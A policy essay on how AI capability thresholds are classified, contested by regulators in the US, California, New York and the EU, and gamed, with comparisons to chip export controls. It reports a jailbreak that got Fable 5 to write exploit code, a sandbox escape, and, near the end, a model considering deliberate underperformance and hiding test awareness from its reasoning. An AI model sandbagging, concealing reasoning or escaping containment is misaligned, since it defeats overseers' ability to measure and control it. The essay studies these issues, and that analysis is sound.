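In most of these disputes, everyone knew roughly what the product could do. State and Boeing agreed that the chip was a gyroscope and that it worked in missiles. Seagate and Commerce disagreed about the legal effect of how the drives were made, but neither needed hundreds of experiments to learn what the drives could do. Commerce told GAO that about 80% of classification requests needed extra research, but export officials can usually get the missing information from a data sheet, the manufacturer or a laboratory measurement.

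An AI developer often has to run tests to learn the kind of facts that an exporter can look up. OpenAI first classified Astra's cyber abilities as uncertain partly because of the threshold's wording and partly because it did not yet know whether the model could break into a hardened browser. Even a precisely worded threshold would not have settled the second question, which OpenAI could answer only by having the model try.

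The 2013 test is hard to copy for AI models. A developer could adopt its structure, with a broad catch for any model that reaches an alert threshold and a short list of acceptable reasons for release. But the civil-equivalent release depends on comparing known specifications. Two valves of the same size and pressure rating will do much the same job, while two models with the same benchmark score may differ greatly on a task the benchmark doesn't include. Releases based on developers' intent would be even less useful, because a general-purpose model can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody planned. The QRS-11 began as a commercial product and later became a missile part, but its performance could be measured from the start.

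A model's effective abilities can also grow after release, whereas a hard drive's capacity stays fixed after it is sold. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts when its developer classifies it. A year later, users have better tools and prompts, and the model succeeds in 30% of attempts, though its weights have not changed. The original classification may have been right for the tools available at the time, but it would now be wrong.

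Seagate could not recall 7.4 million drives, but an AI developer that has kept control of its model's weights can still restrict access. To use that advantage, it has to keep looking for mistakes after release. Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model when that version has gained enough ability, but this rule would not necessarily prompt it to retest an unchanged model that better tools had made more dangerous.

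## How governments review or override a developer's classification

The US government can also make a developer restrict access to a model after release. It first did so on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

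*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* describes the threat behind the deadline. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for 18 days.

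### What Amazon found

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass these safeguards (a jailbreak), and the government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

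The government has published little of its reasoning. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration complained Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. The letter relied partly on a rule about the risk that foreign military intelligence services, including those of China and Russia, would obtain a product. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that this risk had some factual basis, given reports of the models' offensive abilities.

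Anthropic objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic later found that every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

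The two sides largely agreed on the model's capability. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. They disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filters still reaches nothing dangerous. It said Amazon's method had not got past this safety margin.

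The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's results were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence about what the same method might have produced for someone who kept trying, because a few harmless results can't show that a filter would hold against harder requests. Anthropic said the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, which partly answers this worry, but it was judging its own product. The government's case was also incomplete, because a weakness in Fable 5's filters doesn't explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer filters and was available only to vetted partners.

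Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer knows how to prevent every jailbreak. This objection is convincing if any jailbreak was enough for the government to act, but Commerce never explained its standard. Four members of Congress from both parties asked for that standard on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested all of them against the same standard, and whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem.

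### How the controls ended

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during everyday programming, a minor inconvenience that customers still face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If that was also true of the old safeguards, the finding weakens the case for the original letter as much as it supports withdrawing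 it.

Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help the testers. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to Spencer Fane, the withdrawal letter lists three more general commitments: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly described the work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much vaguer test than whether a filter blocks a jailbreak.

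Some people suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. Officials also asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported, but they made that request before a general release, whereas Anthropic received a legal order after one. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether the difference was due to the models, the companies' behaviour or politics.

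### Is using a model an export?

Anthropic complied with the letter, but one of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion had employees in Canada who could no longer use Fable 5.

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce extended export law in the letter by treating the AI model itself as controlled technology and by treating letting someone use the model over the internet as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought BIS didn't already have it.

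People who use Fable 5 exchange text with it but never see its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet showing object code to a foreign national in the United States doesn't count as an export. The analogy helps Anthropic, but the company has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities through distillation, which makes Commerce's reply harder to dismiss.

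Commerce might have had a better case if it had pointed to particular answers from the models. A detailed explanation of how to make a controlled product could itself be controlled technology, even if a model wrote it. But Commerce named no such product in its letter and restricted the models as a whole.

The order's scope is also hard to reconcile with one of its legal grounds. The rule on military intelligence concerns a defined set of countries, but Anthropic needed a licence for every foreign national, even Canadian civilians. Commerce also relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The members of Congress asked whether it had followed the consultation and public notice process that the statute requires for such controls.

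In 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created and then abandoned a control category for model weights. The category would not have solved the problem, because it covered transfers of the weights, not ordinary use of a model. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put models of concern in a temporary category for new technologies and publish the technical limits. Developers could then classify their own models against a known rule, as exporters do.

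Courts have limited power to settle these questions because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary court review of agencies. A challenger mainly has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce withdrew the letter a week after Legion LegalTech sued, which probably left the court little to decide. Encryption exporters had earlier obtained relief in much the same way.

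### Who can question a classification now

Besides individual letters, governments have four regular ways to review a developer's decisions. They differ most in how much officials see before a model's release.

| Regime | Who classifies first | What officials see | How a company can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US is-informed letter | The developer, under its own policy | Whatever evidence reaches Commerce | Negotiate, or sue on limited grounds |
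| US testing framework | The developer chooses whether to ask; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides | The model, for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners | The executive order provides no appeal |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, under its own published framework | The framework, reports on models and internal use, and some incidents | Defend itself in court if the Attorney General sues |
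| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, under its own published framework | The framework and reports of safety incidents | Defend itself in court if the Attorney General sues |
| EU AI Act | The developer, mainly by adding up training computation | A notification, then any documents or model access the European Commission demands | Argue against the classification, ask for reassessment, or go to the EU courts |

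### The federal testing framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for testing models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber ability and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold and therefore a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while still developing a model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

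This is the closest US policy comes to a government classifying a model's capabilities itself, but it applies only to cyber abilities. Anthropic still decides whether a model has crossed CB-2, and OpenAI whether one is High in biology. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. It also states that it gives nobody a right to enforce the order against the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA can only try to persuade the agency.

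On 3 August, a White House official said that the administration had finalised its voluntary AI safety tests, but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration still had not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it.

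*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who know the framework as saying that it exempts models whose weights are public. These models were less capable than the best American ones at the time, so the exemption may have let few dangerous models through. The exemption would be much harder to defend if open models caught up. A threshold based on cyber ability would leave out the weaker open models without a separate exemption.

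The secrecy may also favour large companies, because a company that has seen the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train on them and attackers could learn from them, but these reasons don't apply to the procedure, the definition of a covered model or the choice of trusted partners.

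The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the framework for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and judge models against it, which leaves no outside expert able to catch errors. The paper recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take more time and staff, but it would give the government the same separation of duties that AI companies need.

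Several critics think the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had really created an involuntary licensing system, citing the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes a similar view of the August framework. A developer would have reason to cooperate after seeing Anthropic lose access to its own product within hours. However, cooperation may not offer much protection, since Anthropic says it had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release.

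### California and New York

California relies on the developer's own framework. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes their thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed model. The law concerns catastrophic risk. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes this as a material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through acts such as expert-level help with weapons.

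California's government sees some information that the public doesn't. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These reports could matter most for automated AI research. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the general approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims.

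So far, the law gives officials information about a developer's classification but little ability to verify it. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to get state approval for a classification or submit a model for testing. If a developer honestly decides that its model falls just below a vaguely worded threshold, the Attorney General would have difficulty proving that it broke its own framework. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

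A developer can limit its legal obligations by choosing which document to use for compliance. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. On her account, Anthropic classified Mythos 5 under CB-2 as part of a voluntary policy, and California couldn't punish the company just for breaking that policy. Gallagher's article isn't a neutral assessment, because it presents the work of the Midas Project, a group that campaigns against weak safety commitments. But if she is right about the two documents, SB 53 doesn't make all of a company's promises enforceable.

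Incident reports could reveal that a developer had underestimated a model, but California's law requires them only for the worst incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because the incident caused no injury or catastrophic harm and happened during a safety evaluation. Mission Local reports that California's Attorney General has nevertheless announced an investigation. OpenAI, which fought the bill, has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

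New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could build expertise by comparing reports from several companies, but each developer will still classify its own models first.

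### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test in February 2026, a month after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI released the model without safeguards its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

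OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of staff, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex did not show this autonomy. OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

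OpenAI had itself classified the model as High in cybersecurity, so the complaint was about what should follow from that classification. OpenAI's answer depended on ruling out a second ability, which it acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, although beating competitors on a benchmark doesn't show that a model can work alone for long periods.

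Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the framework. Even if it is ambiguous, OpenAI wrote it and could have clarified it before the release. Seagate also interpreted a disputed rule leniently, but the government had written that rule. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and California could reasonably treat safety frameworks the same way, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

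The Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion, of which $1 million is about 0.00014%. A company is more likely to worry about bad publicity or a long court case than about the fine. The law also excuses misleading statements about compliance that were reasonable and made in good faith, which could help a company whose interpretation was wrong but plausible.

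### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities of a model with "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this figure or learning that it will reach it, so a company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations may have to give notice before the model is trained.

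When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. For example, if a training run goes badly and the model performs far below the best ones, the company could submit test results to show that the amount of computation overstates the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the category. The developer has to make the case for an exemption, much as Anthropic had to under its own 2025 policy.

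The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's capabilities, training data, number of users and other factors. This lets it catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only if it gives new and detailed reasons. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU courts.

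All of this determines only whether a model belongs to one broad category, which almost certainly includes every model discussed here as a close call. Whether Mythos 5 can replace a weapons expert is a separate question. Companies address such questions under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define their own levels of risk, assess each model and send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must show compliance another way.

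The Commission has stronger powers than California if it doubts a company's answer. It can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and ultimately require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The regulator's information may still be incomplete. Developers must report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines these only for AI systems (products built around a model), not for the models themselves. So a developer could be unsure whether it has to report something dangerous that an unreleased model does during testing.

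A company facing restrictions in the EU also has more procedural protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commission normally has to give its reasons and allow at least ten working days for a reply. It can skip this step in an emergency, so it too might act on a report like Amazon's before hearing the company. It would then have to hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

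## How classifications can be gamed and what limits it

A developer games a classification when it changes the result without changing the danger. For example, it could train a model to fail the particular questions in its virology test, which would lower the score but leave the model just as dangerous. Removing virology papers from the training data isn't gaming if it leaves the model unable to help anyone make a pathogen, because the classification then falls as a result of the lower danger.

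Honest error differs from gaming because nobody chooses it. For example, Anthropic did not plan for faulty tools to slightly change Opus 4.8's test scores. The two can look identical from outside, since a test that is too small gives the same low score whether or not the developer made it small on purpose. Gaming can also be legal and quite open, as the best-documented case shows.

### Chips built to the limit

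On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under one entry in the rules, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

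Nvidia therefore had to reduce only one of the two figures. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that the A800, made for Chinese customers, transferred 400 gigabytes per second. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) says that Nvidia and others left the peak processing performance of such chips unchanged, so the A800 still scored 4,992. Nvidia did the same with its stronger H100, cutting the transfer rate by about half to make the H800, according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*. Nvidia said in a statement carried by The Express Tribune that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control".

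The A800 was only partly a case of gaming. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange data, and the A800's slower links made this less efficient. But BIS believed that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

BIS dropped the data-transfer limit in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, just over 13 months after the original rule. A data-centre chip now needs a regular licence for restricted destinations if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. The table shows how the rule applies to a data-centre chip with a total processing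 performance of 2,000.

| Area | Performance density | Result for restricted destinations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mm² | 6.7 | Regular licence |
| 500 mm² | 4.0 | Lighter procedure, with an expedited licence for China |
| 700 mm² | 2.9 | No licence under this entry |

A designer can still escape the rule by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but larger chips cost more to make. Splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones on the same circuit board doesn't help, because BIS adds their performance together. Both are good features for a measure to have because they make gaming expensive even where they don't prevent it.

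The research firm Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the new rule as a warning to designers not to make high-performance chips for China, because "the rules will catch up". Nvidia still made one for that market. Its RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers with a score of about 5,285, now needed an expedited licence for China. In December 2023, Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D there, with about 11% fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,700. This was less like gaming the rule than the A800 was, because Nvidia slightly reduced the processing performance that BIS wanted to limit.

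Nvidia also made the H20, a data-centre chip that scored 2,368, below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density would have needed an expedited licence. The H20 had very fast memory, which helps in running a finished model but isn't counted in the score. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected errors in the rule in April 2024 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, but the H20 stayed below the limits. BIS eventually stopped it with the is-informed letter of April 2025. In January 2026, BIS began considering licences for some stronger chips for China case by case, but it did not change how exporters calculate performance.

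Closing each gap made the rule harder to follow and extended it to more products that are harmless, such as gaming cards. Companies had told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 version of the rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rejects that complaint but accepts that longer notice reduces confusion. BIS had given little notice in 2022 because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

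The 2022 rule joined two conditions with "and", so a company could escape it by failing to meet either one. AI thresholds with two required conditions have the same weakness. OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that its framework required the extra safeguards only for a model with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. That doesn't show OpenAI was gaming its framework, but a company that wanted to could start by making sure its model failed one condition.

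### Weak tests and convenient versions

AI developers seldom have a precise numerical threshold to design a model around, but they run the tests, so they can influence the measurement instead. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts will probably succeed at least once in 50 attempts, but has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. A company that saw this rate in a pilot test and wanted a low classification could run only ten attempts in the main test, hoping to report truthfully that the model never succeeded in the main test.

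A developer also chooses how to score the results. One of Mythos 5's eight attempts at designing RNA sequences beat the best human participant, but Anthropic bases its higher mark for notable ability on the average of all eight, which fell short. The average is a fair measure of reliability, but the top score matters more if an attacker can tell which design is best.

Anthropic didn't change the rule after seeing the results. When it added two scoring methods that separated recent models more clearly, it kept the existing cutoffs for the old scores and set none for the new ones.

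A developer can make gaming harder by committing to specific tests in advance. Anthropic did this in its first policy but dropped it in October 2024, instead requiring an argument that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic had some experience of this from the policy's first year, when its testers replaced placeholder tasks for autonomy with ones they considered better, and it then had to list the change as a possible breach of its own rules.

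This is a weakness, but it doesn't mean developers must have complete freedom. Before each round of testing, a developer could write down which results would count as crossing the threshold. It could also run the old tests alongside any new ones for at least one model, so that readers would see if the two sets gave different results.

Developers also choose which version of a model to test, since they save several during training. Each version's score varies partly by chance. If five versions have a true score of 70 and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of four points, the lowest of the five will average about 65. A developer that reported only that score would make its model appear weaker than it is.

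Anthropic's human trials for Mythos 5 used an earlier, helpful-only version. Anthropic didn't directly compare that version with the final one, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. Testing an earlier version is defensible because human trials take time and the final version arrives late. But another developer could base its classification on an earlier version it knew to be weaker.

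Whether the developer tests a model with its filters on can matter even more. Fable 5's filters detect most cybersecurity requests and pass them to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. A developer that tested only the public product would give the same weights a much lower classification. Anthropic avoided this by reporting the results for Mythos 5, which runs without those filters.

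Outside testers can catch such choices if they test the model themselves. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outsiders a nearly final version to assess some dangers, including autonomy, but *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found no sign that the company had done so for chemical and biological weapons. The review suggests that an outside assessor should at least see the private data behind the decision and be able to ask questions, as SecureBio did for a recent risk report.

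On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on site, with protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is different from repeating the tests behind a classification.

The main weakness of outside re-testing is that the company still supplies the model. It could provide a weaker version, or provide the right one too late for thorough testing. A digital fingerprint of the weights would let a tester confirm that the model under test is the one on sale without revealing the weights, but it wouldn't show whether the tester had tools as good as the company's.

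### The minor update

Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A company could avoid such a duty by describing each new model as a small improvement.

How well this works depends on the baseline. Suppose "significantly" means 10% better on some scale, and each new model is 6% better than the last. If the company compares each new model with the last one it tested thoroughly, the second release is 12% better and needs an analysis. If it compares each model only with its predecessor, six releases can add up to a 42% improvement without any of them needing an analysis.

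Anthropic's rule is closer to the safer version, because a model with no published analysis can't become the baseline. But a system card counts as an analysis, so a short card that mostly referred back to the previous model could move the baseline up without adding much evidence.

Honest comparisons with earlier models save developers a lot of work. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly on the basis that it was no more capable overall than Fable 5. It also placed Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 below its AI-research threshold because they were weaker than an earlier model that was already below that threshold. Anthropic didn't use this argument for Mythos 5, which was stronger than any earlier model, and instead assessed it against the threshold directly.

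A developer could limit misuse of the argument by naming the last fully tested model in every system card and setting a date for the next full test, however small the updates seem. But some of these tests would be unnecessary and would take up experts' time that might be better spent on a model closer to a threshold.

### Rewriting the threshold

A developer can also change the definition of the threshold rather than the test. Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, on 26 May 2026 and released Mythos 5 on 9 June. The table compares the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) with the current wording.

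| Part of the threshold | April 2026 | Current wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | Harder to cross |
| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Probably easier, since a stronger team needs less from the model |
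| Size of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |
| Comparison | None | What the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier, since help from newer models can't make this one look less important |

The revision was not simply a relaxation, because it lowered the amount of harm required to meet the novel-weapons threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy "super high" because of that requirement.

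The change of verb still mattered most for Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help expert teams but not replace most experts. That help alone would not have put the model above the old threshold, which also required the weapons to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19. But to place the model below the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue about the size of the harm.

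Anthropic said it changed the threshold because the new one better tracked the threat it was concerned about. Two days after the revision, it explained the change more fully in the system card for Opus 4.8. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the card as calling the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". Anthropic believed that its past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also work for the new one. That may well be true of the earlier, weaker models, but it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would have been classified the same way under both thresholds.

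Timing alone doesn't prove a motive. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July. On about two days in five during that period, a new version was no more than two weeks old, so a release could easily have followed one by chance. Only two of those versions changed the novel-weapons threshold, which lowers the figure to about one day in five and makes the coincidence more notable, but still not very unlikely. Such changes could also come just before a release for an innocent reason, because people examine a threshold most closely when a model is approaching it. Anthropic later disclosed that Mythos 5 was near the threshold and added new filters to the public version, which also counts against a cynical reading.

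Better evidence would be a record of which Mythos 5 results the people who drafted the change had seen by 26 May. Anthropic's change log doesn't include this. It gives the date, a link to a marked-up comparison of the two versions and a one-clause explanation of the change. Outsiders couldn't make the comparison above without dated logs like this one, but such logs don't establish why a developer made a change, which is what someone who suspects gaming needs to know.

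On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. Eleven days earlier, it had said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI wanted the framework to bring together safeguards for training and release, and to reflect what future models could do and where they would operate. Axios reported that OpenAI told reporters its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face.

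A company that announces a rewrite of its framework before it has classified a model could use the rewrite to move the threshold. OpenAI had a rewrite pending when it classified Astra on 1 September, but it applied the existing framework and chose the stricter classification, Critical.

Other developers could make this order a rule. For the first model after a revision, a developer would publish its classification under both the old and new wording and explain any difference. This would take little extra testing, because the same evidence would usually serve for both. It would be less useful when the old threshold was badly flawed, since the developer might have to announce a crossing it had good reason to think meaningless.

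A notice period for policy changes would also help. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. BIS also changes its rules at short notice, but it has no chips of its own to classify. Mowshowitz argues that because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, the whole arrangement depends on trust. This is slightly overstated, since the board can refuse a change and outsiders can criticise it, but neither could have delayed Mythos 5 once the board had agreed.

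### When the model underperforms on purpose

A model could lower its own classification by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer might then miss that the model has crossed a threshold, even if the developer did nothing wrong. Anthropic has seen limited signs of sandbagging in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which occasionally considered underperforming on dangerous biology tasks. Leftover safety training could explain this, so it isn't evidence that the model planned to stay below a threshold.

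Evaluators look for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning and by comparing its scores across versions and related tasks. An unexplained drop on only the dangerous tasks would be suspicious. They can also train the model further on a task to see whether a hidden ability appears.

Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognised that it was in a test or thought about how it would be graded, but didn't always include this in its written reasoning. That reasoning was also denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Anthropic also looks for signals of test awareness in the model's internal activity and suppresses them to see whether its behaviour changes. This can reveal some kinds of sandbagging but can't rule out all of them, because researchers may suppress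 the wrong signal.

### Staff reports and penalties

Employees are often the only people who know why a test was small or why a threshold changed. In February 2026, Anthropic widened its channels for reporting breaches and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. If an investigation confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, Anthropic promises to tell the board promptly, but says only that it "may" tell the public.

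These channels cover breaches of the policy, but gaming often breaks no rule. An employee who thought that ten attempts were too few, or that a new threshold was too convenient, might have no breach to report. Protection would be more useful if it covered anyone who reported that a published classification was misleading, even if the company had followed its own procedure. Some of those reports would be ordinary scientific disagreements, so someone independent of the testing team would have to sort them.

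Penalties deter companies only if they are large enough. Suppose a lower classification would save a developer $50 million by avoiding a delay, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a regulator will find out. If it cared only about money, a penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter it. At the same odds, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter it only if it stood to gain less than $100,000.

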